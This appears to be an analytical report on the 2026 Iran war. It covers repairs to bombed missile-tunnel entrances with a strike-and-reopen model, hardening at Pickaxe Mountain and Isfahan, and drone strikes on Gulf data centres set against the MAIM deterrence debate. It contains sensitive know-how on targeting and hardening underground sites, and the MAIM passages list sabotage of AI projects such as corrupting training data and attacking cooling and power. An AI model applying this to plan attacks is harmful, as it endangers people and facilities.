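The number of usable bases matters more than the number of open entrances, and CNN's totals allow a rough estimate of it. The 18 facilities had nearly four struck entrances each on average. If the 19 entrances still blocked were concentrated at a few average-sized bases, they could have closed five completely and left 13 open. If they were scattered, every base might have had a way out. According to L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* (2026), crews at Dezful,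 in the south-west, had opened four of five entrances by 12 May, which is nearly as useful for moving launchers out as having all five open.

The images could not show whether tunnel roofs had collapsed further inside, but the missiles had probably survived. Experts told CNN that the stockpile, which they estimated at around 1,000 missiles, was too deep for strikes at ground level to have damaged it much.

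### How long the repairs took

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran was repairing bombed sites faster than expected (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*). At a reported missile base near Kangavar, in western Iran, images from March showed damage to two tunnel entrances and their access road. Images from weeks later showed freshly dug entrances and a paved road. The Journal found that the strikes had often collapsed only the entrances, leaving the weapons inside untouched.

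Strikes in March buried the entrances at Dezful, and four were open by 12 May. Reopening those four therefore took at most about six to ten weeks, depending on when in March the bombs fell. Work was slower at Kermanshah, where heavy bombs appeared to have hit the base by 3 March and rebuilding was still under way in early June.

These times fall between the five days at Isfahan in June 2025 and the roughly three months of digging at Punggye-ri.

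Iran has given a much longer repair time for the Shahid Mirzaei tunnels, a pair of ordinary highway tunnels between Bandar Abbas and Hajiabad in Hormozgan province. Press TV's *Iran to complete reconstruction of US-destroyed tunnels in Hormozgan by late December* (2026) reports that American missiles destroyed their stone entrances and exits. In mid-October, Iranian officials still expected the work to take more than two more months. If the damage dates from before the pause in late July, the repair will have taken at least five months.

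Press TV is Iranian state media and has reasons to stress damage to a civilian road, but it is still believable that a road tunnel would take longer to reopen than a missile tunnel. Road engineers have to make a tunnel safe for the public, with a sound lining and permanent portals, while a missile crew only needs a gap wide enough for a lorry and can accept some danger from loose rock. The government may also have sent its best crews and machines to the missile bases first. Estimates based on civilian tunnel repairs would therefore probably overstate how long a military entrance stays shut.

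### A model of closing and reopening

The effect of repeated strikes depends on two periods. Let R be the number of days crews need to reopen an entrance after a strike, and S the number of days it then stays open before the attacker hits it again. Each cycle lasts R + S days, and the entrance is open for S of them. Over a long campaign the share of time it is open is:

S / (R + S)

CNN's May count suggests a value for R. If every blocked entrance had the same chance of being cleared on any given day, the share still blocked after t days would be e^(−t/R). CNN found 19 of 69 entrances still blocked 53 days after the ceasefire, which gives an average clearing time of about 41 days. The average could be shorter, since some of CNN's images were weeks older than its report, or longer, since Iran had opened some of the 50 cleared entrances before the ceasefire. Forty days is a reasonable round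 number for crews working mostly undisturbed.

S depends on how long the attacker takes to notice that an entrance is open, confirm it and send an aircraft. With R = 40 days and an assumed S of 5 days, an entrance is open for 5 days in every 45, or 11 per cent of the time.

That would be a good result for the attacker if the base had one entrance. If it has several, all leading to the same halls, it can operate whenever at least one of them is open. With n entrances that open and close independently, this happens for a share of the time equal to:

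1 − (R / (R + S))ⁿ

Dezful has five entrances. With each one shut for eight-ninths of the time, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45 per cent.

| Days to reopen (R) | Days until the next strike (S) | One entrance | At least one of two | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 40 | 1 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 40 | 5 | 11% | 21% | 45% |
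| 40 | 20 | 33% | 56% | 87% |
| 90 | 5 | 5% | 10% | 24% |

The first row uses a clearing time of five days, as at Isfahan in 2025, and the last row uses three months, as at Punggye-ri. If crews can clear rubble in five days, bombing the entrances of a large base every ten days achieves almost nothing.

The attacker gains most by reacting faster. Keeping 69 entrances on a 45-day cycle takes about 1.5 successful strikes a day. Cutting S, the time a reopened entrance stays open before it is struck again, from five days to one shortens the cycle to 41 days and raises the requirement only to about 1.7 strikes a day. But a base with five entrances would have at least one open on 12 per cent of days, down from 45 per cent. Most of the extra effort is surveillance, because someone has to watch every entrance every day. The aircraft that the Journal described waiting over Iranian bases could do this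 only because Iran had lost most of its air defences.

### Where the model fails

The weakest assumption is that the entrances open and close independently of each other. If the attacker struck all five on the same day and the crews reopened them at the same pace, they would all be open during the same five days, and the base would have a way out 11 per cent of the time. If the crews could stagger the work so that no two entrances were ever open together, it would have one 56 per cent of the time. Defenders would try to stagger the reopenings, and attackers would try to prevent this by hitting each entrance as soon as it opened.

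R is not fixed either. In the model the attacker waits until an entrance is open, but in the real war aircraft attacked the diggers. Destroying an excavator may add days or weeks, and a crew that keeps losing machines may never finish. Repeated bombing could also break up the rock around the portal until it is easier to dig somewhere else, as apparently happened at Punggye-ri. The war also destroyed factories, bridges and ports, and repairing them required the same bulldozers as the missile bases. On the other hand, crews get better with practice.

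The formulas describe an average over many cycles, but the main campaign was shorter than one cycle. With R at 40 days, an entrance closed on 28 February would not have reopened before the ceasefire. Yet according to CNN, digging during the war kept Iran's missiles in action, so some entrances must have taken much less than 40 days to reopen. Crews probably began with the entrances that had the least rubble in front of them, which made the early reopenings faster than average.

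The share of days an entrance is open is also an imperfect measure of what a base can do. A launcher that gets out still has to cross a damaged road while aircraft watch, and the launchers in the canyon near Shiraz were destroyed on that trip. But a base doesn't need its entrance every day. Five days might be long enough to move a large part of its missiles and launchers to other hiding places, after which closing the entrance again would achieve little.

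The attacker may also miscount the entrances, since hidden exits would add to n without the attacker knowing. Some bases have silos, vertical or slanting holes through which missiles can be fired from inside the mountain, and these would count as extra openings. A base near Khormuj, in the south, is believed to have nine silos. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the CNA Corporation, told the Journal that Iran had largely given up on firing from underground because silos are difficult to reuse.

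### Launchers, missiles and the two readings of the campaign

By mid-April CNN had published an image of engineering vehicles clearing debris from a tunnel at a missile base in Khomein. CNN's sources described a US intelligence assessment that about half of Iran's launchers were intact after a month of fighting. Israel Hayom adds that many of those launchers might be buried.

Whether a buried launcher counts as a loss depends on the date. In late March, buried launchers could not fire, so the attackers had in effect removed more than half of Iran's launcher force. By the end of May, Iran had opened most of the entrances in CNN's sample and could presumably use many of those launchers again. The number of intact launchers was a better guide to Iran's strength after the ceasefire than during the fighting.

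In April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the digging, telling Iran it would be recovering its remaining launchers and missiles "with no ability to replace them", Mediaite reported. If that had been true, the attackers could have treated the remaining weapons as a shrinking stock. By late May, however, American intelligence assessments indicated that Iran was already replacing launchers and had restarted drone production, according to a CNN report cited by Gulf News.

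Hegseth may have been more accurate about the more advanced missile parts. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at King's College London, thought the plants that make components such as carbon fibre could take months or years to rebuild, though Iran might have stored some of these parts underground. Destroying a surface factory can therefore have a longer effect than closing a tunnel, but it doesn't eliminate the missiles already made. Lair told CNN that Iran could keep firing those as long as it had launchers and crews.

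Lair had called the bases a weakness in March. In May he praised the "entombing and suppressing" of the missile force as an American tactical success, but said it could become a strategic failure without reasonable war aims. Timur Kadyshev, a missile specialist at the University of Hamburg, focused more on the difference in cost, saying that the attackers had used very expensive weapons while for the recovery "it's just bulldozers".

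There is good evidence for both views. In the model's terms, the attackers kept S to days or less at the bases they were watching, and Iran's fire stayed low for the rest of the war. After 8 April S had no limit, and most entrances opened within two months. The closures met the attackers' most urgent need, reducing the number of missiles arriving while interceptors were scarce, but did not achieve the objective President Trump had set in March of "completely degrading" Iran's missile capability and launchers. Entrance strikes could have contributed to that objective only if the attackers had been willing to keep bombing for as long as Iran was willing to dig.

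Kadyshev's cost comparison is fair, but it leaves out the damage the missiles would have done. If a closure kept even a few dozen of them from being fired at cities during the worst weeks of the war, it may have been worth the price of the bombs. This can't be calculated from the published figures, because nobody knows how many launches the blocked entrances prevented.

Iran kept working at its bases through the autumn. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026) cites a BBC Verify report of 6 November that images taken that month showed digging and new buildings at two major missile sites, Garmdareh near Tehran and Shahroud in the north. Iran was also repairing bombed bases. The purpose of the new digging is unclear from the images. If it produced more entrances, another campaign would have to close more of them to get the same result.

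The war still had no peace settlement on 4 December. According to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and President Trump argued that it did not need to resume military action but said it would "make sense" for Israel to do so once it had a new government.

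## Pickaxe Mountain: how builders and attackers adapted, 2025 to 2026

The tunnel complex under Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, usually translated as Pickaxe Mountain, was one of the few Iranian nuclear sites that neither the United States nor Israel had bombed by late November 2026. It is about 2 kilometres south of the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran was still building it when American bombers attacked Fordow in June 2025, so its engineers have been able to strengthen the entrances knowing how that attack went. The American military has reportedly prepared weapons tests in similar rock.

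### The site and its depth

In July 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, broke out in a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said Iran would build a larger, more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", according to Rodgers in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*. Work started the same year.

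No inspector has been inside the facility. The IAEA has asked for information and access, and Iran has reportedly never replied, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). In September 2025, while Iran was keeping inspectors out, President Masoud Pezeshkian said satellite images could not show what was happening there and called for inspectors to check. CSIS considers three uses likely: the centrifuge assembly plant Salehi announced, an enrichment plant, or workshops for weapons-related work such as making uranium metal.

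According to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found four entrances in satellite images, two on the east side and two on the west, each 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall. Rodgers counted a fifth on the south side in September 2025. A bank of earth in front of it suggested that Iran was not using it. A separate tunnel complex from 2007 lies under a neighbouring peak inside the same security perimeter.

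Published estimates of the complex's depth range from 80 to 135 metres. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security estimates that parts of it are 80 to 100 metres down, according to *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US* (Babayani, 2026). The Wall Street Journal put the tunnels at 100 to 135 metres, according to *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026).

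CSIS distrusts the estimates of 80 to 100 metres because, it says, they rely on how much rock the crews have dug out, and a tunnel produces the same amount whether it runs up, down or level. If a tunnel dropped 1 metre in every 10, a hall 300 metres along it would be about 30 metres lower than if the tunnel were level, but the spoil heap would look the same.

The disagreement about depth matters less than it seems, because even 80 metres is twice Hart's best case for conventional penetrators in moderately hard rock. CSIS cites a reported reach of 60 metres for the largest American bomb, but that figure must apply to much softer ground than the granite here. The exact depth would matter more if the attackers hoped to break centrifuges with shock alone.

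### Six years of construction

In autumn 2025, analysts disagreed about whether the June attacks had made Iran build faster. Rodgers thought Iran had stepped up the work. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw the late stages of a project already under way, with no expansion or acceleration.

CSIS's later satellite radar study gives some support to both. Radar satellites send pulses at the ground and record how strongly they bounce back. Walls, buildings and graded roads return much more of the signal than flat desert does, so changes over time show where people have been working. CSIS found heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, then a quieter period until January 2026, apart from some changes in late 2025. After January 2026, it found more road activity than at any earlier time in the site's history.

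During the 2026 surge, radar returns grew stronger, bare soil decreased, and crews were flattening and removing the spoil heaps. CSIS concluded that the crews had probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior. It doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuing, security had not visibly increased, and the images showed only construction vehicles.

Israeli intelligence reportedly believes Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. Ben-Yishai writes that they were surviving or lightly damaged machines from the bombed plants, and that Iran first had to clear the damaged tunnels. But Rodgers saw virtually no activity at the three bombed sites in images up to the end of September, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The access points to the underground halls at Natanz were still unrepaired in July 2026, according to Israel Hayom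 (2026). The machines could have come from storage elsewhere. CSIS could neither confirm nor rule out the reported move. President Trump said in July that Iran "may have" moved the centrifuges but that it meant nothing without uranium (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*).

### What each change to the entrances does

By September 2025 Iran had extended one of the eastern portals and one of the western ones. To extend a portal, crews build a frame outward from the tunnel mouth and cover it with rock, gravel or sand, moving the opening farther from the mountainside. A bomb aimed at the visible opening then wrecks the extension first, and the original mouth in solid rock may survive. But the extension is a cut-and-cover structure, which conventional bombs can break. Its added length also does little to weaken a blast.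 By the rule Sepp reported, a tunnel 6 metres wide would need to be 3 kilometres long to damp a blast wave fully, and a 30-metre extension adds 1 per cent of that.

The shape of the entrance probably helps more. CSIS describes the portals as U-bends, which keep a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and reduce the shock that reaches the halls.

Crews have also been pouring concrete over the entrances. An image from 10 February 2026 showed what looked like fresh concrete on top of one entrance and a concrete pump beside it, according to *Iran fortifies underground complex near nuclear site, satellite images show*. A thick slab can slow a bomb, break it or set it off before it reaches the tunnel below, but the protection is limited. Iran had capped the air shafts at Fordow with concrete before the American raid, and according to General Caine, one bomb at each shaft was enough to remove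 the cap.

Rock and soil on top of the concrete absorb some of the blast, keep a bomb from exploding directly against the slab, and make the structure's outline harder to see from above. In August 2025, Albright and colleagues saw crews at the 2007 complex laying thick concrete slabs over the entrances and then covering the slabs with soil. Iran had also added alcoves beside one entrance, which Albright and colleagues thought might hold utilities for the main tunnel. If so, Iran was moving some of the most fragile equipment under cover.

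In April 2025, before the war, the Institute for Science and International Security took the wall around the site as a sign that Iran was increasingly worried about someone entering the tunnels undetected. By September, crews had finished the wall and were putting up a fence behind it, so that an intruder would have to cross the strip between them. Images at that point showed no lights, cameras or watchtowers, and Albright and colleagues thought the barrier would probably not stop a prepared team.

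### What hardening cannot protect

This work makes it harder to send a bomb or a blast wave down the tunnels, and closing a portal may now take more weapons. But anyone can still find the portals and the roads to them in commercial satellite images. A strike that fails to penetrate the concrete can still crater the road outside or bring rock down in front of the opening. Heavier construction could also lengthen repairs after a successful strike, because broken reinforced concrete is slower to clear than loose earth.

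Hardened entrances also do not protect a power supply that comes from outside. Months after Israel destroyed the transformers and generators at Natanz, Iran had not replaced them, according to Rodgers. This is weak evidence of how long such repairs take, because a plant with wrecked centrifuges needs little electricity. Air shafts may be another weak point at Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS could not tell from public sources whether the site has any as vulnerable as Fordow's, and it expected Iran to have learned from the attack on Fordow.

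### Filling the tunnels at Isfahan

Iran protected its tunnels at Isfahan by making them impassable, as it had done once before. UNB's *Iran likely filled tunnels at nuclear sites ahead of US strikes* reports that satellite images taken on 20 June 2025, two days before the American attack, showed lorries dumping soil into the tunnels. Crews cleared at least one entrance soon after the raid.

In late January 2026, as the threat of a new war grew, Iran began burying the entrances to the Esfahan tunnel complex again. Images from that month showed two being filled, and by 9 February crews had backfilled the third, L'Orient Today reported. The middle and southern entrances were no longer recognisable from above, and analysts saw no vehicles near any of the three, according to Iran International's *All entrances to Esfahan nuclear tunnel complex now completely buried*. The war began less than three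 weeks later.

Albright's institute, quoted in The Jerusalem Post (2026), gave two reasons for the work: soil in the tunnel would dampen the effect of an air strike and slow down special forces trying to seize or destroy the uranium. A blast wave travels easily along an empty tunnel but loses energy quickly in packed earth. Soldiers who reached a filled portal would have to bring digging machines and defend the ground while they dug.

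Filling 50 metres of a tunnel as large as those at Pickaxe Mountain would take only about 2,400 cubic metres of earth, or some 240 loads for a lorry that carries 10 cubic metres. A crew with a large excavator could probably remove it in a few days if left alone, but a raiding party would find it much harder to stay that long.

Blocking the entrances also keeps the owner out. Iran can accept this for stored uranium, because nobody needs to reach it until Iran decides to use it. Soil was still blocking the entrances at Isfahan and Fordow in July 2026, according to Israel Hayom, and analysts believed that more than half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was at Isfahan. Iran had therefore left much of its most valuable nuclear material out of reach for five months.

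A working enrichment plant could not operate for long under those conditions. Its operators need air, and they have to change shifts, replace broken parts and move uranium in and out. They could fill the spare entrances and keep one open, but an attacker would then have only one to close. A site under construction needs its entrances even more, because every load of concrete has to pass through them. That is probably why Iran hardened the portals at Pickaxe Mountain in February and buried those at Isfahan, although the two sites faced the same threat.

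Filling the entrances also gave the United States part of what it wanted, because Iran could not move the uranium out through them without first digging them out.

### Why nobody had attacked

The simplest explanation for why Pickaxe Mountain escaped attack in June 2025 is that there was little inside to destroy. Albright and colleagues judged that the complex was not operational then and thought this could be a key reason. Ben-Yishai also describes it as empty or nearly empty, with no settled purpose.

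By mid-2026 that explanation had weakened, at least for anyone who believed the reports about centrifuges. Ben-Yishai argued that an attack would need proof of nuclear activity, more of the largest penetrator bombs, and plans accurate to within metres. The bombs were scarce after the raid on Fordow, and only the B-2 can deliver them in combat. The bombs' successor is still in development, with prototype work due to last until late 2028, according to The War Zone's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*.

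Planning is the hardest of these requirements to meet quickly, because someone planning to send bombs down a shaft would have to know where it leads. American specialists studied Fordow for more than 15 years, and inspectors had walked through its halls. But Spencer Faragasso of Albright's institute said of Pickaxe Mountain, "We don't have internal schematics", in NZCity's *Iran's mysterious Pickaxe Mountain a 'candidate' for new nuclear activities*.

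An attacker in 2026 had few bombs, a poor idea of the layout and no proof that anything important was inside, so a strike risked using up the bombs on an unfinished building site and showing Iran which parts to strengthen next. But each month of delay gave Iran time to pour more concrete.

### Alternatives to destroying it

CSIS suggested that the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan. Analysts whom Babayani cites also mention damaging access routes or supporting infrastructure. The War Zone also raises the possibility of bombing stretches of tunnel that run closer to the surface than the main caverns. Collapsing one would block the tunnel farther in than a strike on the portal, but the attackers would need to know the tunnel's route under the mountain.

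Having several portals makes a complex harder to close. In the model used for Iran's missile bases, a complex with four connected portals has at least one open 38 per cent of the time if each takes 40 days to reopen and is struck again 5 days later. If hardening and deeper collapses stretched each repair to 90 days, the figure would fall to 19 per cent. Both figures assume that the attacker keeps striking portals after they reopen.

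Closing the entrances would probably have the most effect during construction, because work inside would stop once the crews ran out of materials. After the plant was finished, closing them would interrupt only the movement of supplies and staff.

A ground raid could in principle destroy the equipment and find out what was there, which bombing cannot do. In October 2026 Trump said he did not expect American troops to take part in an attack on the complex, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump rules out US troops in Iran* (2026). He did not dispute reports that the military was considering the "mother of all bombs", a very large blast bomb. It does not burrow, so it would suit entrances and surface buildings better than halls under granite.

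The remaining option was an agreement. In the memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran agreed to maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program". CSIS found that construction continued rapidly afterwards, and Albright's institute called the work a violation. Iran could argue that finishing a building does not change its nuclear work, which is a reason for any future agreement to cover construction explicitly.

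CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable and thinks only a diplomatic settlement that outsiders can verify is likely to last. An agreement to close Pickaxe Mountain would need to allow inspectors inside, because one that covered only the entrances could fail. North Korea blew up the entrances at Punggye-ri in front of journalists and reopened a tunnel four years later.

### Testing against granite

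The United States has been improving its own methods at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the Defense Threat Reduction Agency has granite tunnels for testing weapons against buried targets. One test site dates from 1995. An older one nearby is no longer much use because repeated explosions have fractured its rock, according to a 2015 study by the US Army Corps of Engineers. Bombs would probably go deeper in broken granite than in an intact mountain, so realistic tests need fresh rock.

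On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, the agency announced an urgent contract to prepare the 1995 site for a live test. Its officials wrote that the test would "validate classified capabilities against rapidly emerging threats". They did not invite competing bids, and chose a contractor that already had heavy equipment and security-cleared staff at the range. CNN found signs of digging there as early as 16 to 18 February, and the work continued into mid-March, according to Israel Hayom (2026).

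CNN reported in September that the planned test was connected to the Iran war. Its unnamed sources described a need for a way to attack Iran's deepest sites and said the test would probably simulate strikes on particular nuclear facilities. CNN could not confirm that the test took place. The contract papers do not mention Iran, and The War Zone points out that the range is busy enough that the digging could have been for another project. The timing and the rock make the sources' account plausible, but the account doesn't establish that the planners had Pickaxe Mountain in mind.

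Such tests can show how far a bomb gets through granite, how a blast spreads in a tunnel and whether a fuse detects when the bomb breaks into an open space. Planners still depend on intelligence for the layout of a facility inside an Iranian mountain, and Iran is now working mostly indoors, where it is harder to observe.

### The position in late 2026

Trump repeatedly threatened the site from July onwards. On 2 November he said American forces "might have to go after" it and could finish the job "in an hour", according to *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). On 26 November he said the United States would "absolutely" hit it if attacks resumed, but had seen no "real activity" there. The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* noted that he had not announced a decision to attack.

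By then Albright's institute had identified another new underground site in Iran, near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan complex. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that visible work began in December 2025 and that images from 24 November 2026 showed at least four active tunnel entrances, a perimeter wall and several checkpoints. The institute called the pace of work unusually fast and would not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, who had studied the missile bases during the war, thought the entrances looked like those of another missile base but said it was too early to tell.

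## AI data centres as targets, and the case for burying them, 2025 to 2026

Iran's enemies bombed its tunnels because they feared what Iran was making or storing inside. In March 2025, nearly a year before the 2026 war, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that governments would come to fear each other's large AI projects in the same way and would sabotage them. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

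### Why AI projects look easy to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might invent weapons its rivals could not counter, perhaps including a way around nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival has reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to restrain all states, because a government that expects others to wreck its project has less reason to rush.

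The threat works only if attacking is easier than defending. The paper describes a series of escalating measures, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. The next step is open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants. The last is physical attacks on the same places, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.

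*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, gave further reasons to think the attacker has the advantage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few very large buildings, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from its research.

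### What MAIM's advocates say about burial

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, so a state determined to protect its project might bury it. They give several reasons why this would not work well:

- Construction could take three to five times as long as for a standard data centre, adding several years.
- The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, leaving less for chips.
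- Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a much harder problem than cooling the smaller sites that exist.
- If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the halls would be prohibitively difficult.
- Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site while it was being built or threaten something else the owner valued.

The delay is believable. Iran started on Pickaxe Mountain in 2020 and was still working on it six years later, although an owner who began with a dry, disused mine would have less to dig. Delay also matters more for AI than for uranium, because chips bought on schedule would already be four years old if the hall opened that late.

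The paper names cooling systems and power plants as targets in general, but it does not say that an attacker could use a buried cluster's reliance on them to disable it from the surface. Its case against burial rests mostly on the time and money required and on the threat from spies. The history of functional defeat would strengthen that case.

They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They argue that an agreement would be useful even if fortification is impractical, because rumours of a hardened project could frighten a rival into acting.

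During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos. Many strategists thought this made war less likely, because a country whose missiles could survive an attack had no need to fire them early. But if the owner of an AI cluster is using it to seek dominance, burying it would protect what a rival fears, and the rival would want to attack before the roof was finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state fortified its AI project and refused inspections and talks, others would have "ample confirmation" that it was hostile. Fortification is weaker evidence of hostility now than it was in 2025, because since March 2026 any company with a data centre near a war has had an ordinary reason to fortify it.

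### The drone strikes of March 2026

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recorded the effects of the Iranian strikes on its public status page (AWS, 2026). Its region in the United Arab Emirates had three "availability zones", groups of data centres kept separate so that one accident should not stop them all.

In the late afternoon of 1 March, local time, objects hit a data centre in one of the zones, causing sparks and a fire. The fire brigade shut off the mains supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had exploded close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted power, and in some places water used to put out fires did further damage.

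Losing the first zone had caused limited trouble. Amazon designs its main storage service to survive the total loss of one zone, and the service worked normally until the second zone failed. Customers then had great difficulty storing or retrieving data, and nobody could start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, although the third zone was undamaged.

*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outages affected banks, among others. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the facilities supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the buildings served military customers, civilian customers or both, and whether the attacks had hindered any armed force.

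Amazon repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the repair time. On 1 March it expected recovery to take hours, and on 2 March at least a day. On 30 April it wrote that restoring normal operations would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore the data and other resources held only in the first zone. It was replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening. That was still its latest public update on the UAE in mid-November, eight and a half months after the first strike.

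Amazon's sites in Bahrain fared worse. SMEX, a digital rights group, reports that further Iranian attacks damaged them in March and April. Amazon's entire Bahrain cloud region became unavailable after a second zone failed in April, and the company has given up on recovering data stored only there. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the drones, and Iranian state media said it had been destroyed. SMEX also cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, so both sides may have treated such buildings as targets.

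Even the owner, whose engineers could enter the buildings, first estimated that recovery would take hours, but ended up with a permanent loss. An outside observer would have had little chance of predicting this in the first week.

### How far the strikes apply to a buried site

The strikes show that a few small weapons can put a large surface data centre out of use for most of a year. One hit also caused several kinds of damage, as the fire forced a power shutdown and the water used to fight it ruined equipment the drone had missed. In Bahrain, even a near miss caused damage.

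A hall under rock would have escaped most of this. Drones of that kind carry far too little explosive to break through several metres of rock or reinforced concrete, so an ordinary cut-and-cover bunker might have protected the computers. Deep burial is needed only against an enemy with heavy penetrating bombs.

The Gulf strikes damaged the buildings, the power supply and the computers together, so they don't show what would have happened if drones had hit only a buried site's transformers and cooling equipment. Amazon's updates don't show how much of the delay came from broken servers and how much from repairs to power and cooling. The war also slowed the recovery. Amazon was trying to protect its staff in a region still under attack, and it had already told customers to leave, which reduced the pressure to reopen quickly.

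These were also ordinary cloud data centres, storing many customers' records, some of which existed nowhere else. An attack on a training cluster would destroy less irreplaceable data if the owner regularly copies the model to another site. But it would disrupt the work more, because a single training run uses thousands of chips at once and cannot easily continue if only a third of them survive.

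### Plans to go underground, and the sites that exist

The UAE has gone further than any other government in discussing burying AI data centres. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September 2026 and based on six unnamed sources, said the country was quietly changing its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The original design put the whole campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The new one would probably spread most of the capacity across the country and put some of it underground. Officials were also considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

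The first phase is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. It is expected to go ahead above ground with some added protection. Iran's armed forces had named it as a possible target in an April video. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and did not confirm the changes.

The UAE's plan combines several kinds of defence. Spreading the sites out would force an attacker to hit more of them, each with its own power and cooling. Air defences and jammers are meant to stop drones before they reach the sites. The sources also mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The extra power and cooling may do the most to keep a buried site running. Mountains seem to be intended for a limited amount of sensitive data, and storing it takes much less electricity than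 training large models. Nothing in the report suggests that the UAE intends to put a gigawatt of AI chips inside a mountain.

Nobody has built anything close to that. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves, but most are small. One of the largest is the Lefdal Mine in western Norway, a former olivine mine that draws cold water from a fjord and has been marketed as having room for about 200 megawatts. Green Mountain's site near Stavanger, a former NATO ammunition store, also uses fjord water. Iron Mountain's data centre at Boyers, Pennsylvania, is in an old limestone mine and uses water from an underground lake for cooling. The Stavanger and Boyers sites run at tens of megawatts at most.

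Lefdal at full capacity would therefore match only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The finished cluster would need five sites of Lefdal's size, and the whole campus would need 25. All three older sites also depend on an unusually good supply of cold water, which a desert mountain lacks. The sites show that computers can run well underground, but they are weak evidence that a gigawatt of AI chips could run there.

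Commercial doubts may hold the Gulf back before engineering problems do. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease more than a year after the project was announced.

### Whether the threat of sabotage deters

The best case for burial is that it rules out easy attacks. A government might be tempted to stop a rival's AI project with a few drones, especially if it thought the rival would not start a war over one building. If the chips were under a mountain, it would need scarcer weapons, better intelligence and probably repeated strikes, and it might decide that the attempt was not worth the risk.

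Few people have defended this position in print. Wildeford and Delaney come closest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, where they list underground data centres among the reasons an attack might fail. They describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this alternative risky and do not firmly recommend it.

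Their main claim is that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. A rival may not know how advanced a project is, particularly if it is underground. An attack might fail, or the owner might move the work elsewhere. The attacker could also face retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would presumably be more provocative.

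Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, so MAIM can work without anyone knowing who did the damage. They also think the red lines can be clear enough. Their main example is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, leaving time to intervene.

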